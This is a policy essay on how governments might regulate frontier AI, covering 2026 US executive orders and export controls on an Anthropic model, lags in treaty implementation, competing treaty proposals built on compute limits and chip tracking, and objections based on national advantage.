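On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary testing framework. Developers may ask the government whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model" and may submit it for early examination, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order forbids officials from turning the framework into compulsory licensing, as Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* explains.

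Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists questions outsiders could not answer in October, including whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. This matters for any international agreement because a ban on sharing would end joint work like the review of Fable 5, which Britain and the United States both examined before its release.

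The order against Anthropic came ten days after the voluntary one (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). The Commerce Department used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The department's legal authority is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that although the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Export law also treats "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or code. In January the House of Representatives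 had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

The government lifted the controls in stages. It first let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June it removed the controls entirely, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access would return the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic promised the government more access to its models before release, according to GovCon Wire.

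Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that companies now need permission to release a frontier model, whatever the June order says about licensing. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

A president can therefore act within hours and without Congress, much faster than bank regulators could in 1988. If an agreement required its members to keep powerful models from outsiders, the administration could try to implement it with export controls. But export law is a much weaker basis for making a company report incidents, test its models or stop a training run at home. Courts can also intervene, and the digital rights group EFF notes that a judge had blocked earlier federal sanctions against Anthropic.

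Bank regulators could adopt the Basel Accord because Congress had already given them explicit power to set capital requirements. No statute gives American officials a comparable power over frontier AI.

### Crises and delays

A disaster could create the missing political will. Governments had some warnings in 2026, including the jailbreak scare in June and the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks that autumn, but none has produced a binding international rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* concedes that people may act only after they see concrete harm. It calls for companies to report incidents, partly so that smaller harms can build support for a treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft agreement so that leaders would have one ready if they suddenly wanted it.

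Even if governments reached an agreement suddenly, they would still need time to pass domestic laws to implement it. Britain passed its implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention 3¼ years after signing, and the United States took 5¾ years. If governments signed an AI treaty at the Manchester summit in November 2027 and moved at the same speed, Britain would pass its law in early 2031 and the United States in August 2033.

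AI changes a great deal in that time. According to Belfield, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2, released in 2019. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts made in 2025 whose median dates for AI automating AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. If those forecasts are right, the American law might come into force after the automation it was meant to govern.

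Some rules would suffer from this much more than others:

| Rule | Effect of a delay of several years | How to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Governments miss early warnings, but the duty still fits later models | Define incidents by the harm or loss of control, whatever the technology |
| Testing before release | The duty still makes sense, but the tests go out of date | Put the duty in the statute and let an agency update the tests |
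| Limits on training | Companies may already have built what the rule was meant to prevent | Have the statute refer to a limit that an international body can change quickly |

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve, even if nobody builds anything dangerous in the meantime. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after 5¾ years a model within the limit could be as capable as one that would have needed about 54 times the limit when negotiators set it (2⁵·⁷⁵ ≈ 54). In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested licences for models trained with more than roughly 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download from January 2025, used about four times that, according to Scher and colleagues.

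National law may lag behind when an international body revises a limit, as it did after members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. A statute that refers to whatever international limit is current would avoid this delay.

### Three plans for an agreement and the laws they need

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in 2023, when governments were planning the first AI safety summit. It would certify states instead of companies and, like the FATF, would assess both a state's laws and how well the state enforces them. To qualify, a state would need to license large training runs, the companies behind them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. It might also have to ban AI products from uncertified states and stop selling chips to those states.

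Writing the trade bans into each member's law is the plan's best feature. Governments often fail to punish a violator because each hopes another will bear the cost. Under this plan, punishment is automatic, and a government that wants to spare a violator has to change its law. But if one or two big markets left, the others might follow.

The plan only partly puts international agreement before domestic regulation. It assumes that the leading states have already begun to regulate AI, and it predicts that licensing and liability rules will probably emerge in the coming years. Three years later, the American framework explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

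The conditional treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) depends less on trade. Government AI institutes would set a computing threshold and examine every model above it during training, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Legislatures would need to pass laws that give the institutes a right of access, create a power to halt training, require security audits, and impose reporting duties on cloud and chip companies. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and both the United States and China would need to join.

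The difficulty is deciding what counts as "unacceptable". The decision to pause would rest largely on evaluations, which the paper says can't give complete confidence in a model's safety. The quarrel over Fable 5 suggests that two national institutes could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

Scher and colleagues' proposal would avoid most such judgements by banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations outright. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. States would also have to outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

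*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would impose similar duties. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it to a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need to run non-stop for two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The cut-off spares ordinary users and makes it slow to break the ban in secret.

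The deadline is very tight. The United States took three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force to declare its chemical plants. States could meet the deadline only if their laws and inspectors were ready beforehand. The usual gap between signing and ratifying would give them time to prepare. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist today and offer a staged version.

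### The case for legislating first

Belfield's plan and the advice from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which Belfield helped to write, start with national law. Each step is useful even if no international agreement follows. In Belfield's plan, the duty to report very large training runs could become a duty to assess their risks, and eventually a requirement to get permission for them. Tighter security, data-centre audits and government approval for model releases would develop alongside. Only companies that accept oversight could build up large stocks of advanced chips.

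A national law can also reach foreign developers. Caputo and colleagues proposed that a British act apply to any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. Britain would rely on foreign regulators' assurances where it could and act directly in an emergency. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition.

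Supporters of an agreement can reply that these laws are not in place. Belfield built on American reporting rules that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Oxford group was advising on a British frontier AI bill in December 2024, and Britain still has no such law. Legislating first also causes delays, and a government can repeal a purely national rule without breaking a promise to other countries.

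Belfield's side can reasonably answer that an agreement needs national officials who can test models and question companies, and that signing a treaty does not produce them. The United States could not settle a disagreement with one of its own companies about a single jailbreak, so it is poorly placed to check anyone else's compliance.

The weight of each argument depends on the rule. A country loses little by requiring incident reports before others do, and it gains information immediately. If it is the only one to cap training, it gains about six months, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and gives up its lead.

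### The objection from national advantage

McBride and Thierer oppose binding treaties on AI, whether domestic or international law comes first. They argue that the United States leads in AI and will gain most from it, so any limit it accepts helps China catch up. They expect authoritarian governments to sign and then cheat, and say that checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which no rival would grant. They also argue that countries don't agree on what "safe" means, and that a treaty could restrict speech protected by the US Constitution.

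The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the warning about cheating. The free speech objection to the plan to ban research is also serious, since American courts might strike down a law against publishing an algorithm.

Scher and colleagues would answer that their agreement relies on tracking chips rather than on trust. These chips are expensive, specialised and made by very few companies, and both governments could also use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. McBride and Thierer argue that the cost of training advanced models is falling fast, so counting chips will reveal less each year. Scher and colleagues partly agree, warning that verification may become harder the longer governments wait.

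If limits on American companies help China, a purely domestic limit helps it more than a mutual one, because China gives nothing in return. Someone who accepts that premise but still thinks some limit is necessary should therefore prefer a mutual one. The Trump administration has shown that concern for national security can lead the government to restrict American developers as well as to shield them from regulation.

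### Negotiating and legislating together

Governments can bring some rules into force before an international agreement and others after. Congress could require incident reports and testing now, give an agency the power to adjust the details, and instruct the president to seek matching rules abroad. The same statute could include training limits that take effect only once other leading states accept them.

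The closest precedent is American policy on bank capital in the 1980s, when a single statute required minimum capital levels at home and directed officials to press other countries to strengthen theirs. If the talks in Basel had failed, American banks would still have had to meet a minimum.

Britain could do its part too, as the Commons business committee wants. An act on incident reports and access to models would give British negotiators a text to show other governments, and it could require ministers to revise the details once the Manchester Compact exists.

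The banking precedent does not fit China. Japanese banks needed access to the New York and London markets, but Chinese developers can reach users everywhere by publishing their model weights, and China is unlikely to accept a text that the United States and Britain wrote without it. For AI, the first agreement between two governments, which in banking led others to join, would have to be between the United States and China.

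The long American delay in implementing the final part of Basel III shows the risk of giving regulators so much freedom. Congress could reduce that risk by setting statutory deadlines after which a minimum version of each rule would apply automatically.
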